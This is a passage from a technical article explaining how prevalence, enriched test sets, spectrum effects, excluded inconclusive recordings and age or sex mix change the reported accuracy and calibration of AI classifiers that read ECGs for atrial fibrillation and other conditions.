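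The evidence for this distinction between diagnostic and prognostic models comes from cardiovascular prediction models in general. Across 1,170 external validations of 342 models, relative changes in AUC varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. Only 11 of the 342 models were diagnostic, so the comparison supports the distinction only modestly and doesn't show how stable a rhythm classifier's AUC is.

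The chance level of the area under the precision-recall curve equals the prevalence, so it changes with the make-up of the test set. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, recommend the measure for rare conditions because readers tend to overlook how many false alarms can occur even when specificity looks good. Their argument is fair when the test set has the same prevalence as the clinic, but on an enriched set the area is as misleading as the PPV.

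AUPRC is not a better way than AUROC to choose between models just because a diagnosis is rare. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that AUPRC can unduly favour improvements in subgroups where the diagnosis is more common. In a pooled ECG set, that could mean choosing a model merely because it improved on recordings from the hospital that supplied most of the atrial fibrillation cases.

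A diagnosis that is rare in the test set can still have a high area. In *CODE-II*, Abreu, Paixão and colleagues (2025) trained a network on ECGs from the Brazilian telehealth service to recognise 66 findings, including arrhythmias, and tested it on 8,475 recordings from other patients of the same service. Atrial fibrillation made up 2.6% of the test set and had an area of 0.950, slightly above the 0.931 for normal ECGs, which made up 40.1%. Isorhythmic dissociation, in which the atria and ventricles beat independently at nearly the same rate, made up 0.3% and had an area of only 0.074.

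Abreu and colleagues report the prevalence beside each area, a practice worth copying. Dividing the area by the prevalence, which is the chance level, is less helpful because the highest possible ratio falls as prevalence rises. The area is about 37 times the chance level for atrial fibrillation and 2.3 times for normal ECGs, but normal ECGs make up 40.1% of recordings, so no classifier could exceed 2.5 times for them.

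### Probabilities and thresholds tuned on an enriched set

Many classifiers present their scores as probabilities. These scores are calibrated if, for example, about 30% of recordings scored 0.30 have the diagnosis. Calibration depends on prevalence, so a model that is perfectly calibrated on a balanced set can give badly wrong probabilities in a clinic. Testing on a set with the same artificial mix as the training set will not reveal the problem.

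Suppose a model is calibrated on recordings, half of which show atrial fibrillation, and a patient's ECG scores 0.95. The correction in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) multiplies the probability of each class by its new share divided by its old share, then rescales the results to add up to 1. At a clinic with 2% prevalence, atrial fibrillation gets 0.95 × 0.02/0.50 = 0.038 and other rhythms get 0.05 × 0.98/0.50 = 0.098. The corrected probability is 0.038 / (0.038 + 0.098), or 28%. A score of 0.50 becomes 2%, and a score of 0.98 becomes 50%. For a classifier that allows several diagnoses at once, the same calculation applies to each diagnosis separately, with "present" and "absent" as the two classes.

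The correction needs the clinic's prevalence, and an error in that estimate makes the result wrong. If the true prevalence were 4%, the score of 0.95 would mean a 44% probability. The correction also assumes, like the AUC theorem, that recordings within each class have the same distribution in both places. It cannot fix a model that was already poorly calibrated, because the adjustment leaves any error in the log-odds unchanged, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out.

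Ozek, Mohan and colleagues (2026) oversampled patients with weak heart function and weighted them more heavily when training the model in *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*. At three hospital sites that had supplied no training data, the model's mean predicted risk was 28.4%, while the true prevalence was 8.72%.

The team then applied Platt scaling, which fits a straight line between the model's log-odds and the observed outcomes in a labelled sample. They fitted it on patients from the training sites and applied it to the three new sites, where the mean prediction fell to 8.6% and the AUC stayed at 0.878. Before scaling, the fitted slope was 1.06, close to the ideal of 1, so nearly all of the error was a uniform upward shift, the pattern a change in prevalence produces.

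Oversampling did little to improve the model's ability to rank patients. A version that Ozek and colleagues trained without it had an AUC of 0.875. At the same threshold of 0.45, that version had a sensitivity of 75.6%, compared with 81.2% with oversampling, and a specificity of 84.6%, compared with 81.0%. Lowering its threshold could have produced most of the apparent gain in sensitivity.

Recalibration alone does not reduce false alarms either. If the threshold moves along with the scores, the model flags the same patients, as it did in this study. Recalibration does let doctors read the score as a risk and hospitals set their thresholds accordingly. A hospital willing to check nine ECGs without atrial fibrillation to find one with it should flag recordings with a probability of 10% or more. On the uncorrected scale of the balanced example, that cutoff corresponds to a score of 0.84, and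 a threshold left at 0.50 would flag recordings with as little as a 2% chance of atrial fibrillation.

Under the two bell curves behind the first table, retuning for the best F1 at 2% prevalence gives a threshold of 0.97 on the uncorrected scale and raises F1 from 0.43 to 0.76. Per 1,000 recordings, the classifier then catches about 15 of the 20 cases and raises about 4 false alarms, compared with 19 cases and 49 false alarms before. Much of the fall in F1 therefore came from using a threshold suited to a different mix of diagnoses. The new threshold is not necessarily better for patients, since it avoids only about ten false alarms for each extra case it misses.

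Thresholds can also be unsuitable in the opposite case, when a team tunes them on the natural mix of diagnoses and then tests on a set with extra rare ones. Abreu and colleagues chose each threshold to give the best F1 on validation recordings and kept it for the curated test set. F1 on the test set was zero for three of the 66 findings, including isorhythmic dissociation and multifocal atrial tachycardia (a fast rhythm with several sources in the atria). Likely causes include the small number of validation cases and the changed mix.

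Thresholds chosen with Youden's index, some thousands of times lower, did detect cases of all three. But because the index ignores prevalence, these thresholds also produced far more false alarms. Pooled over all 66 findings, sensitivity rose from 80% to 95% and PPV fell from 63% to 23%. Abreu and colleagues conclude that a threshold chosen on validation data can materially alter the results on a test set with a different mix of diagnoses.

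A hospital may not have labelled recordings to tune on. For this situation, *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) proposes recalibrating with an estimate of the prevalence at the new site, although it examined 30 medical image tasks and none was rhythm classification. An ECG department could take that estimate from its past reports, allowing for the cases its readers missed. The calibration information needed to start such a correction is often missing for programs that predict atrial fibrillation from normal-rhythm ECGs. In *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Electrocardiograms Recorded in Sinus Rhythm*, Mrak, Naji and Dinevski (2026) found that 19 studies of these programs reported calibration inconsistently.

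### An image-based model in Brazil and Germany

The results for Sangha and colleagues' model, which reads images of ECGs, show how much of a real difference in performance prevalence can explain. Their abstract reports an average AUC of 0.99 and an average precision-recall area of 0.86 on the 827 cardiologist-checked Brazilian ECGs, and 0.97 and 0.73 on 21,785 German ECGs from PTB-XL. The averages in their tables are higher, at 0.997 and 0.915 for Brazil and 0.981 and 0.776 for Germany, but the fall in precision-recall area is similar, at 0.13 in the abstract and 0.14 in the tables.

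The shares below come from the counts published by Ribeiro and colleagues for the Brazilian set and by Wagner and colleagues for all of PTB-XL.

| Diagnosis | Share, Brazil | Share, Germany | Precision-recall area, Brazil | Precision-recall area, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-degree atrioventricular block | 3.4% | 3.6% | 0.866 | 0.457 |
| Right bundle branch block | 4.1% | 2.5% | 0.897 | 0.793 |
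| Left bundle branch block | 3.6% | 2.5% | 1.000 | 0.902 |
| Sinus bradycardia | 1.9% | 2.9% | 0.797 | 0.641 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 1.6% | 6.9% | 0.881 | 0.934 |
| Sinus tachycardia | 4.4% | 3.8% | 0.961 | 0.809 |

The average share of a diagnosis is 3.2% in Brazil and 3.7% in Germany. That increase should raise the precision-recall area slightly, so prevalence cannot explain the overall fall. The model ranked the recordings less accurately in Germany. Its AUC fell only from 0.997 to 0.981, but this means that the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from 0.3% to 1.9%. If the scores followed bell curves, such a drop would lower the precision-recall area from about 0.96 to 0.81 at these prevalences, close to the fall that Sangha and colleagues observed. Both measures probably reflect the same loss, which looks larger in the precision-recall area because the diagnoses are rare in both countries.

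Prevalence explains somewhat more for individual diagnoses. Right bundle branch block was less common in Germany, but its AUC was nearly the same (0.995 and 0.996). Under the bell-curve assumption, the lower share would reduce the precision-recall area by about 0.02, roughly a fifth of the observed drop of 0.10. The Brazilian figure is based on only 34 cases, so chance may explain part of the rest.

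Atrial fibrillation was the only diagnosis that improved in the German set, where it was more than four times as common as in the Brazilian set. The model's PPV for atrial fibrillation was 90% in the German set and 80% in the Brazilian one. If atrial fibrillation had been as rare in the German set as in the Brazilian one, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given a PPV of about 65%. The larger share of atrial fibrillation also raises the German average, because the average weights each diagnosis by its number of cases. Atrial fibrillation, the best result, counts for 31% of the German average and 8% of the Brazilian one. With the Brazilian weights, the German average would be 0.75 instead of 0.78.

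First-degree block had the largest fall, from 0.866 to 0.457, although its share barely changed. The fall is not apparent from accuracy, which was 96.0% for this diagnosis in Germany. A program that never diagnosed first-degree block would have scored 96.4%.

The labels may explain much of the difference. On a separate Brazilian test set with routine labels, the model's area for first-degree block was 0.509, much closer to the German figure than to the one from the cardiologist-checked set. Cardiologists also reviewed 120 supposed false positives, the ten with the highest scores for each diagnosis in the routine Brazilian set and in PTB-XL, and judged the model right about all 120. Those were its most confident disagreements with the labels, so label errors are probably less common among its other false positives.

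## How easy and hard cases change sensitivity and specificity

Predicting a classifier's PPV in a clinic from its test results assumes that its sensitivity and specificity will be the same there, but they often differ. Both are averages over the recordings in the test set, and some recordings are much harder to classify than others.

### Averages over easy and hard recordings

Suppose the recordings without atrial fibrillation fall into groups that make up shares w₁, w₂ and so on, and the classifier has a specificity of Sp₁ on the first group, Sp₂ on the second and so on. Its specificity on the whole set is

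Sp = w₁ × Sp₁ + w₂ × Sp₂ + …

A hypothetical classifier has a specificity of 99% on plain sinus rhythm and 80% on rhythms that mimic atrial fibrillation, such as frequent ectopic beats, which make the heartbeat irregular although the P waves are still there. The last two columns of the table give the results of applying each specificity, with a sensitivity of 95%, to 1,000 recordings, 20 of which show atrial fibrillation.

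| Share of mimics among recordings without atrial fibrillation | Specificity | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 10 | 66% |
| A tenth | 97.1% | 28 | 40% |
| Half | 89.5% | 103 | 16% |

The drop in specificity from 99% to 97.1% nearly triples the false alarms. The classifier and its threshold are the same in every row. This is a spectrum effect, a change in sensitivity or specificity caused by how easy or hard the included cases are.

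Apple (2020) published real figures of this kind for the ECG app on its watch, which records a single lead for 30 seconds. In the validation study of its second version, the app correctly identified 436 of the 439 sinus rhythm recordings that it could classify, a specificity of 99.3%. In development tests on people with frequent atrial ectopic beats, the app gave no classification in 19.8% of trials and wrongly reported atrial fibrillation in 23.5% of the rest, a specificity of 76.5%. Conduction faults, which usually leave the rhythm regular, caused fewer false alarms, with 7.9% of trials for bundle branch block and 2.4% of classified trials for first-degree atrioventricular block. If a tenth of the classified recordings without atrial fibrillation came from people with frequent atrial ectopic beats, the overall specificity would be 97.0%.

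The validation study recruited people in normal sinus rhythm with no history of atrial fibrillation, and people with persistent atrial fibrillation. Another 69 recordings fell into neither group, and the app classified 37 of them as atrial fibrillation. The published specificity leaves these recordings out. Counting all 37 as false alarms would lower it to 91.8%. This is a worst case, because the 69 include recordings with heart rates outside the app's range, and some of those may have shown atrial fibrillation. Apple can fairly reply that it does not recommend the app for users with other known arrhythmias, according to the intended use in Innolitics' *ECG App*, but many people with frequent ectopic beats do not know they have them.

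Curated sets can also make a classifier look worse than it would in the clinic. For example, the test set of Herman and colleagues has a high proportion of atrial flutter, one of the rhythms most easily confused with fibrillation, so a classifier's specificity for fibrillation would probably be lower there than among ordinary outpatients. Whether a curated set overstates or understates performance depends on the comparison group. Even a heavily enriched set can be easy if the rest of it consists of textbook normal ECGs.

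Sensitivity is likewise an average over easy and hard cases. *External assessment of an artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram for aortic stenosis detection* describes an earlier ECG model for narrowing of the aortic valve, which is not an arrhythmia. The model detected 83% of severe cases and 68% of moderate ones, so its overall sensitivity depends on the mix of the two in the test set. Atrial fibrillation can be harder to detect in patients with pacemakers, because a pacemaker can make the ventricles beat regularly while the atria fibrillate. A team that excludes these patients doesn't test its classifier on such recordings.

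### An experiment with valve disease

The most direct experiment on the spectrum effect in AI-read ECGs also concerns aortic stenosis. In *Spectrum bias in algorithms derived by artificial intelligence*, Tseng, Shelly-Cohen and colleagues (2021) paired the ECGs of 258,607 Mayo Clinic patients with echocardiograms (ultrasound scans of the heart) taken within the following 180 days, which supplied the reference diagnosis. They used 50% of the patients for training, 10% for tuning and 40% for testing. Of the 102,926 test patients, 88.1% had no stenosis, 8.1% had mild stenosis, 1.2% moderate and 2.5% severe.

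The team trained one network to separate severe stenosis from everything else. For a second, they excluded all patients with mild or moderate stenosis and anyone with a leaking aortic or mitral valve or a narrowed mitral valve, which left only severe cases and people with none of these valve problems. They then tested each network on both patient groups.

| Network trained on | Tested on | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
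|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole range | Whole range | 0.87 | 80% | 81% |
| Extremes | Extremes | 0.91 | 84% | 84% |
| Extremes | Whole range | 0.86 | 83% | 73% |
| Whole range | Extremes | 0.88 | Not given | Not given |

The second and third rows describe the same network at the same threshold, tested on different patients. Specificity falls from 84% to 73%, while sensitivity hardly changes. At the full test set's 2.5% prevalence, a doctor relying on the figures from the extremes would expect a PPV of 12% but get 7%. A buyer comparing AUCs of 0.91 and 0.87 would pick the network trained on extremes, although it does no better on the whole range of patients.

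Patients with mild or moderate stenosis cannot explain the whole drop. They made up 9.5% of the people without severe stenosis, so even if the network had flagged every one of them, specificity would have fallen only to 76%. Some of the loss must come from the patients with other valve problems, whom the team had also removed. An arrhythmia test set could likewise overstate specificity if its normal recordings come only from people with healthy hearts, because a clinic also sees patients whose ECGs are abnormal for reasons unrelated to rhythm.

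When Tseng and colleagues retrained the whole-range network on a sample as small as the extremes group, its AUC stayed at 0.87, so the amount of data did not cause the drop. Testing the whole-range network on the extremes also made little difference, which they take as evidence that the drop comes from the disease spectrum and not from switching test sets as such. An easy test set does not raise every model's score equally, since the network trained on extremes gained 0.05 in AUC from it and the whole-range network gained about 0.01 at most. They call the effect modest in this example. All their patients came from one health system, so the experiment isolates the effect of patient selection but is not an external validation.

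### Older evidence from other diagnostic tests

Ransohoff and Feinstein described this problem in 1978, in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*. They asked why many tests had seemed promising at first but later proved valueless. One reason was that the studies had included too narrow a range of patients with and without the disease. Another was that the people making the diagnosis and the people reading the test had not worked independently. Their two examples were carcinoembryonic antigen, a blood protein used as a cancer marker, and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test, which uses white blood cells to look for bacterial infection.

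Many diseases are defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale, such as blood sugar, and every test has some measurement error. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that errors therefore concentrate among people close to the cut-off, so a study that includes few such people finds few errors. In their hypothetical example, a study of 40 patients with bacterial infections from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic finds a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. In the general population, the same test has a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If 10% of a doctor's patients have the infection, the study's figures imply a PPV of 78%, while the general-population figures imply 50%. Adjusting for prevalence alone would not correct this error.

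Two reviews measured how study design affects the diagnostic odds ratio, which is Se / (1 − Se) multiplied by Sp / (1 − Sp). It equals 81 for a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues, 2006) compared 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses. Studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls had odds ratios 4.9 times as high as those of clinical cohorts, but only five studies had this design and the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 37.3. Lijmer and colleagues (1999) reviewed 184 studies and give a more precise estimate. Studies that recruited patients and controls separately had odds ratios 3.0 times as high as those of clinical populations (interval 2.0 to 4.5).

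If the odds ratio were inflated threefold, a true sensitivity and specificity of about 84% would be reported as 90%. In studies that did not enrol patients consecutively, the inflation was smaller, at 1.5 times (1.0 to 2.1), so a true 88% would be reported as 90%. For case-control designs other than those comparing severe cases with healthy controls, Rutjes and colleagues found a ratio of only 1.1 (0.4 to 3.4). They also note that excluding clear-cut cases, as can happen when the reference test is costly or invasive, makes a test look worse than it is.

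These reviews cover laboratory tests, imaging and physical examination, not AI classifiers of ECGs, so a buyer could not use their multipliers to correct the results reported for an arrhythmia product. They do suggest that the effect of enrichment depends on which cases are added. A test set of clear atrial fibrillation and clean sinus rhythm resembles the design with the largest estimated inflation. A set that also includes flutter, ectopic beats and noisy recordings is less likely to overstate the classifier's performance, and may understate it.

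Pooling studies does not remove the problem. Parker, Gómez Saez and colleagues (2012), in *The impact of including different study designs in meta-analyses of diagnostic accuracy studies*, examined 95 meta-analyses and found that those mixing study designs had about three times the odds of reporting good accuracy as those limited to clinically relevant patients (odds ratio 3.07, interval 1.16 to 8.11). El-Medany, Birdi and colleagues (2026), in *From wrist to heart*, cite a meta-analysis of atrial fibrillation detection by smartwatch ECG with a pooled sensitivity of 86% and specificity of 94%. For both measures, more than 93% of the variation between studies was beyond what chance would produce, so the pooled figures are a poor guide to how a particular watch will perform in a particular clinic.

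### When the AUC should stay stable

The calculations on prevalence relied on van Amsterdam's proof that the AUC stays the same when only the ratio of cases to non-cases changes. He starts from the direction of cause and effect, and defines a change in case mix as a change in how common the causes are while the process that turns causes into effects stays the same.

In diagnosis, the disease causes the findings. A specialist hospital has more patients with the disease than a general practice, but the disease produces the same findings in both, so sensitivity, specificity and the AUC stay stable while calibration changes. In prognosis, the patient's present characteristics lead to the later outcome. A 70-year-old with diabetes may have the same risk of a heart attack in either place, so calibration is stable. The AUC changes because it is harder to rank patients whose risks are all similar.

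Van Amsterdam simulated a diagnostic and a prognostic model in a screening programme, a general practice and a hospital. As prevalence rose from 20% to 33% and then 50%, the diagnostic model's AUC stayed the same but its calibration changed. The prognostic model's AUC changed but its calibration stayed the same. This runs against normal practice, because it implies that if a model's AUC and calibration both stay the same at a new hospital, that hospital was probably too similar to the old one to be much of a test.

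Atrial fibrillation on the trace fits the diagnostic pattern, but "no atrial fibrillation" is not a single condition. It covers sinus rhythm, flutter, ectopic beats and much else, so the range of traces without fibrillation depends on how common each of these is:

P(trace | no fibrillation) = sum over other rhythms r of P(r | no fibrillation) × P(trace | r)

If flutter is more common on a cardiac ward than in a general practice, it makes up a larger share of the ward's recordings without fibrillation. The AUC for fibrillation against all other rhythms can then differ between the two sites, even though flutter looks the same in both. Like specificity, this AUC is an average over the types of negative recording, weighted by how common each type is. If a classifier has an AUC of 0.99 against sinus rhythm and 0.85 against rhythms that mimic fibrillation, its overall AUC is 0.99 with no mimics,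 0.976 when mimics are a tenth of the negatives and 0.92 when they are half.

A developer can apply the theory better by reporting specificity separately for each rhythm in the comparison group. Those figures should carry over to another hospital better than overall specificity does, though not perfectly, since one clinic's patients may have much more frequent ectopic beats than another's. Van Amsterdam acknowledges that reviews of diagnostic models find that sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence, and that real models often use features, such as age, that are not effects of the disease. His result does not cover changes that affect the trace directly, such as noise from a watch's dry electrodes.

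### Recordings left out of the score

Noisy recordings are hard cases, and developers often exclude them when calculating sensitivity and specificity. The validation study of the first version of Apple's ECG app shows how much this can affect the results. It enrolled 602 people, about half of them with known atrial fibrillation, and recorded a 12-lead ECG at the same time as the watch ECG. Three cardiologists read the 12-lead recordings to provide the reference diagnosis. The app classified each watch recording as sinus rhythm, atrial fibrillation, unclassifiable or unreadable. The table adds the excluded recordings back one group at a time, using the counts that Apple published.

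| Recordings counted | Atrial fibrillation correctly named | Sinus rhythm correctly named |
|---|---|---|
| Those the app classified | 236 of 240 (98.3%) | 238 of 239 (99.6%) |
| Also those it called unclassifiable | 236 of 247 (95.5%) | 238 of 245 (97.1%) |
| Also those it called unreadable | 236 of 277 (85.2%) | 238 of 263 (90.5%) |
| Also those with no reported result | 236 of 290 (81.4%) | 238 of 295 (80.7%) |

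Apple's headline figures are in the first row, but it also reports the second and third. The last row probably understates performance, because the missing results include failures to synchronise the recordings, which may be a fault of the study set-up. Apple also warns that real use may produce more inconclusive recordings than its controlled test did.

The app's sensitivity and specificity depend on what people do after an inconclusive result. If they treat it as negative, sensitivity is 85.2% and specificity is 99.6%, with one false alarm among 263 people in sinus rhythm. If they take every inconclusive result to a doctor, sensitivity rises to 98.6% but specificity falls to 90.5%. Neither policy produces both the headline sensitivity of 98.3% and the headline specificity of 99.6%. Repeating the recording might come close if the second one is readable.

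Doctors can often read a tracing that the program cannot. *Clinical Validation of 5 Direct-to-Consumer Wearable Smart Devices to Detect Atrial Fibrillation* (2023) reports on 201 consecutive patients at a cardiology service, 31% of whom had atrial fibrillation. Depending on the device, 17% to 26% of the tracings were inconclusive, but doctors could determine the rhythm in 99% of the tracings they reviewed by hand. Leaving inconclusive tracings out of the score therefore removes cases that the program failed to classify but a doctor could have read.

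The Apple Watch had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 75% in that study, with the 18% of tracings that were inconclusive counted as errors. These figures imply that at least 19% of the patients without atrial fibrillation had an inconclusive result and at most about 6% had a false alarm, so inconclusive tracings caused most of the shortfall in specificity. One investigator told Healio (2023) that accuracy was high for all five devices once the inconclusive tracings were excluded.

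A Belgian hospital study, *Comparative Evaluation of Consumer Wearable Devices for Atrial Fibrillation Detection* (2025), found a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 97.8% for the Apple Watch. It admitted only patients in sinus rhythm or atrial fibrillation, excluded those with pacemakers, allowed up to three attempts at each recording and left out patients who still had no usable recording. For the Apple Watch, this last exclusion removed three of the 30 patients with atrial fibrillation and one of the 92 in sinus rhythm. Counting them as misclassified lowers the sensitivity to 90% and the specificity to 96.7%. For a second device, the KardiaMobile 6L, the patients left out were mostly in sinus rhythm, and the same adjustment lowers specificity from 96.4% to 88.0%.

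Allowing repeat attempts is reasonable, because a user at home can also try again. Leaving out the final failures is harder to justify, and readers can correct for it only if the study reports the number of failures separately for patients with and without the arrhythmia, which many studies do not. Rutjes and colleagues planned to measure how uninterpretable results affect reported accuracy, but fewer than half of their 487 studies reported the information needed. In the Belgian study, patients with poor recordings on the ECG devices had a median age of 74, compared with 68 for the others, so excluding such recordings also makes a test set younger.

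## How the age and sex mix changes the reported figures

Age affects the reported figures even when every recording in a test set is readable. Atrial fibrillation becomes more common with age, and the ECG itself also changes, so a network can learn to give higher scores to older people's ECGs. If most patients with the diagnosis are about 80 and most of the others are about 50, such a network ranks many pairs of patients correctly, which raises its AUC, even if it has learned nothing about the arrhythmia.

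A network can infer age and sex from the ECG alone. *Electrocardiographic sex index* describes a model that distinguishes men's ECGs from women's with an AUC of 0.947 on patients from its own hospital system and 0.916 on an outside dataset. Dupulthys, Dujardin and colleagues (2023) note in *Single-lead electrocardiogram Artificial Intelligence model with risk factors detects atrial fibrillation* that networks can also estimate age quite reliably. Age, in turn, predicts atrial fibrillation. In *Prediction of atrial fibrillation from at-home single-lead ECG signals without arrhythmias*, 2.2% of people under 65 and 6.5% of older people had an episode during two weeks of monitoring.

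Most of the evidence on age comes from models that predict atrial fibrillation from a normal-rhythm ECG. Age matters much more for that task than for identifying the rhythm on the recording.

### How much age can add

Melzi, Tolosana and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing artificial intelligence systems for the prediction of atrial fibrillation*, quote the ages in the test data of a well-known model for this task. Patients with atrial fibrillation had a mean age of 72.3 years (standard deviation 12.7), and the others 59.0 years (16.6). If both sets of ages follow bell curves, age alone would have an AUC of

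Φ((72.3 − 59.0) / √(12.7² + 16.6²)) = 0.74

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. Sex is a far weaker predictor. In an unmatched test set that Dupulthys and colleagues built, 58% of the patients with atrial fibrillation and 46% of the others were men, which gives sex alone an AUC of 0.56.

Age adds most where the signs of disease on the ECG are weak. The calculation assumes that those signs are independent of age, that both follow bell curves of equal width, and that the model combines them as well as possible. If AUC = Φ(z), the combined z² is then the sum of the z² values for age and the ECG signs. The results below are for an age effect worth 0.74.

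| AUC among people of the same age | AUC when the ages differ as above |
|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.76 |
| 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 0.99 | 0.992 |

A classifier that detects atrial fibrillation present on the recording should be near the bottom of the table, because the irregular rhythm is a strong sign. Models that predict atrial fibrillation from a normal-rhythm ECG are nearer the top.

### Wide and narrow age ranges in three screening studies

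Hygrell and Kemp Gudmundsdottir (2023), in *An artificial intelligence–based model for prediction of atrial fibrillation*, tested one network on groups with very different age ranges. They had 478,963 single-lead ECGs from 14,831 people aged 65 or over in three screening studies, SAFER in the United Kingdom and STROKESTOP I and II in Sweden. They trained the network on 80% of the participants in SAFER and STROKESTOP II, and tested it on the remaining 20% and on everyone in STROKESTOP I.

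In SAFER, whose participants ranged from 65 to over 90, the AUC was 0.80 (95% interval 0.78 to 0.83). In the STROKESTOP studies, where everyone was 75 or 76, it was 0.62 in both (0.61 to 0.64 in the first and 0.58 to 0.65 in the second). Hygrell and Kemp Gudmundsdottir conclude that performance improves with a wider age distribution.

Unfamiliar data cannot be the main cause of these results, because the network had trained on other participants from STROKESTOP II and did no better there than in STROKESTOP I. Prevalence cannot be the main cause either, because it does not affect the AUC and was similar across the datasets. According to *Main features of AF prediction studies based on ECGs in sinus rhythm*, cases made up 7.6% of the ECGs in the SAFER data and 8.0% and 9.0% in the two STROKESTOP sets.

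The studies also differed in country and recruitment. STROKESTOP II preselected participants using NT-proBNP, a blood marker that rises when the heart is under strain, according to Karolinska Institutet's *Digital Strategies for AF Detection and Outcome Prevention*. STROKESTOP I, which predated this preselection, had the same AUC, even though a preselected group may be harder to rank because its members' hearts are more alike.

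The age range probably explains only part of the gap. By the arithmetic above, age alone would need an AUC of 0.78 to raise an AUC from 0.62 to 0.80, which is higher than the 0.74 from a group that also included much younger adults. In the home-monitoring study, a model using only age and sex had an AUC of 0.75 among people under 65 but 0.53 among older people. Those were different people, so the comparison is rough. Dupulthys and colleagues also tested their model on hospital patients aged 75 and 76 and got an AUC of 0.72, so a narrow age range does not necessarily lower the AUC to 0.62.

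### Changing only the comparison group

Melzi and colleagues deliberately varied the ages of their test patients. They compared 60 patients from a Madrid hospital, who had a median age of 82.5 and later developed atrial fibrillation, with three different groups of patients who had stayed in normal rhythm.

| Patients without atrial fibrillation | Median age | AUC, network given the ECG | AUC, network also given age and sex |
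|---|---|---|---|
| Similar in age to the patients with it | 82.5 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Random sample | 64 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Deliberately younger | 53 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The patients with atrial fibrillation were the same in every row, so a developer could report anything from 0.79 to 0.98 by choosing different comparison patients. Even in the age-balanced test, the ECG-only network still made errors related to age. Patients with and without atrial fibrillation both had a mean age of 79, but the patients it missed had a mean age of 74 and those it wrongly flagged had a mean age of 82.

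Melzi and colleagues retrained their networks for each comparison, so the table mixes the effects of training and testing. Dupulthys and colleagues separated these effects by testing each model on both matched and unmatched test sets. Their matched dataset had 13,479 normal-rhythm ECGs from patients with atrial fibrillation at a Belgian hospital and 53,916 from patients without it, matched four to one by age and sex. They built the unmatched dataset from the same archive, following the selection rules of an earlier study.

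| Model | AUC, matched test set (median ages 75 and 74) | AUC, unmatched test set (median ages 76 and 57) |
|---|---|---|
| Single-lead network trained on matched data | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Single-lead network trained on unmatched data | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Age, sex and medical history only, trained on unmatched data | 0.65 | 0.86 |

The two networks performed equally well on the matched set. If each had been tested only on its own kind of data, the reported scores would have been 0.74 for one and 0.83 for the other.

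Age may not account for all of the difference. The unmatched set included only ECGs from the 31 days before the first recorded atrial fibrillation, while the matched set included those from 91 days before to a year after, and ECGs taken close to an episode may be easier to classify. This timing difference cannot explain the drop from 0.86 to 0.65 in the last row, because that model used no ECG.

### A diagnosis for which matching hardly mattered

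Siontis, Wieczorek and colleagues (*Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy detection with artificial intelligence electrocardiography in international cohorts*, 2024) tested a Mayo Clinic neural network on patients in Bern, Oxford and Seoul. Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy is an often inherited thickening of the heart muscle, not an arrhythmia. The AUC was 0.922 with 773 patients who had the disease and 3,867 who did not. It was 0.921 when the team kept only two controls for each patient with the disease, matched by sex and to within five years of age.

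There are several likely reasons. The patients with the disease were younger than the unmatched controls, with a median age of 56 against 65, so a tendency to score older people higher could only have lowered the network's measured performance. Its developers had also trained it on controls matched by age and sex, so learning to use either would have helped it little. The disease also has a strong effect on the ECG, and only 11% of the patients with it had a normal ECG, compared with 57% of the controls.

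Matching raised the specificity from 87.7% to 90.4% at the same threshold. In the unmatched data, specificity fell from 94% in controls under 40 to 81% in those aged 80 or over, so replacing older controls with younger ones should raise it. The number of false alarms can therefore change even when the AUC is stable.

The same probably applies to a rhythm classifier. Matching by age should barely change its AUC for atrial fibrillation, but older patients have more ectopic beats, conduction defects and pacemakers, so an older comparison group is harder to classify. An unmatched AUC can be very misleading for conditions that are common in old age and cause only subtle ECG changes.

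### What a matched set can estimate

A team that matches controls by age must still account for age in the analysis. Suppose a classifier has an AUC of 0.80 among people of the same age, and older people without the diagnosis score about as high as younger people with it. Suppose also that half of each group is older in a matched test set, while in an unmatched set 80% of people with the diagnosis and 20% of those without it are older.

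| Pair being compared | AUC for such pairs | Share of pairs, matched set | Share of pairs, unmatched set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same age group | 0.80 | 50% | 32% |
| Older person with the diagnosis, younger without | 0.954 | 25% | 64% |
| Younger person with the diagnosis, older without | 0.50 | 25% | 4% |
| **AUC over all pairs** | | **0.76** | **0.89** |

The unmatched figure is higher than 0.80 because it includes the contribution of age. The matched figure is lower because half its pairs still compare people of different ages, and in those pairs the age difference acts as noise. Janes and Pepe (2006), in *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve*, explain that matching alone does not adjust for age, and that an unadjusted analysis of a matched study is biased downwards. The Belgian study's AUC of 0.74 is a single figure over all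 ages, so it may slightly underestimate accuracy among people of the same age.

The covariate-adjusted AUC that Janes and Pepe propose would be 0.80 in this example. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the diagnosis scores higher than a randomly chosen person of the same age without it. To calculate the curve behind it, a team finds what share of the controls of the same age score higher than each case. The sensitivity at a false-positive rate of t is then the share of cases for whom this figure is t or less. If accuracy differs with age, the adjusted curve is an average of the curves for each age, weighted by the ages of the people with the diagnosis:

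adjusted sensitivity at t = sum over ages a of P(age a | diagnosis) × (sensitivity at t among people of age a)

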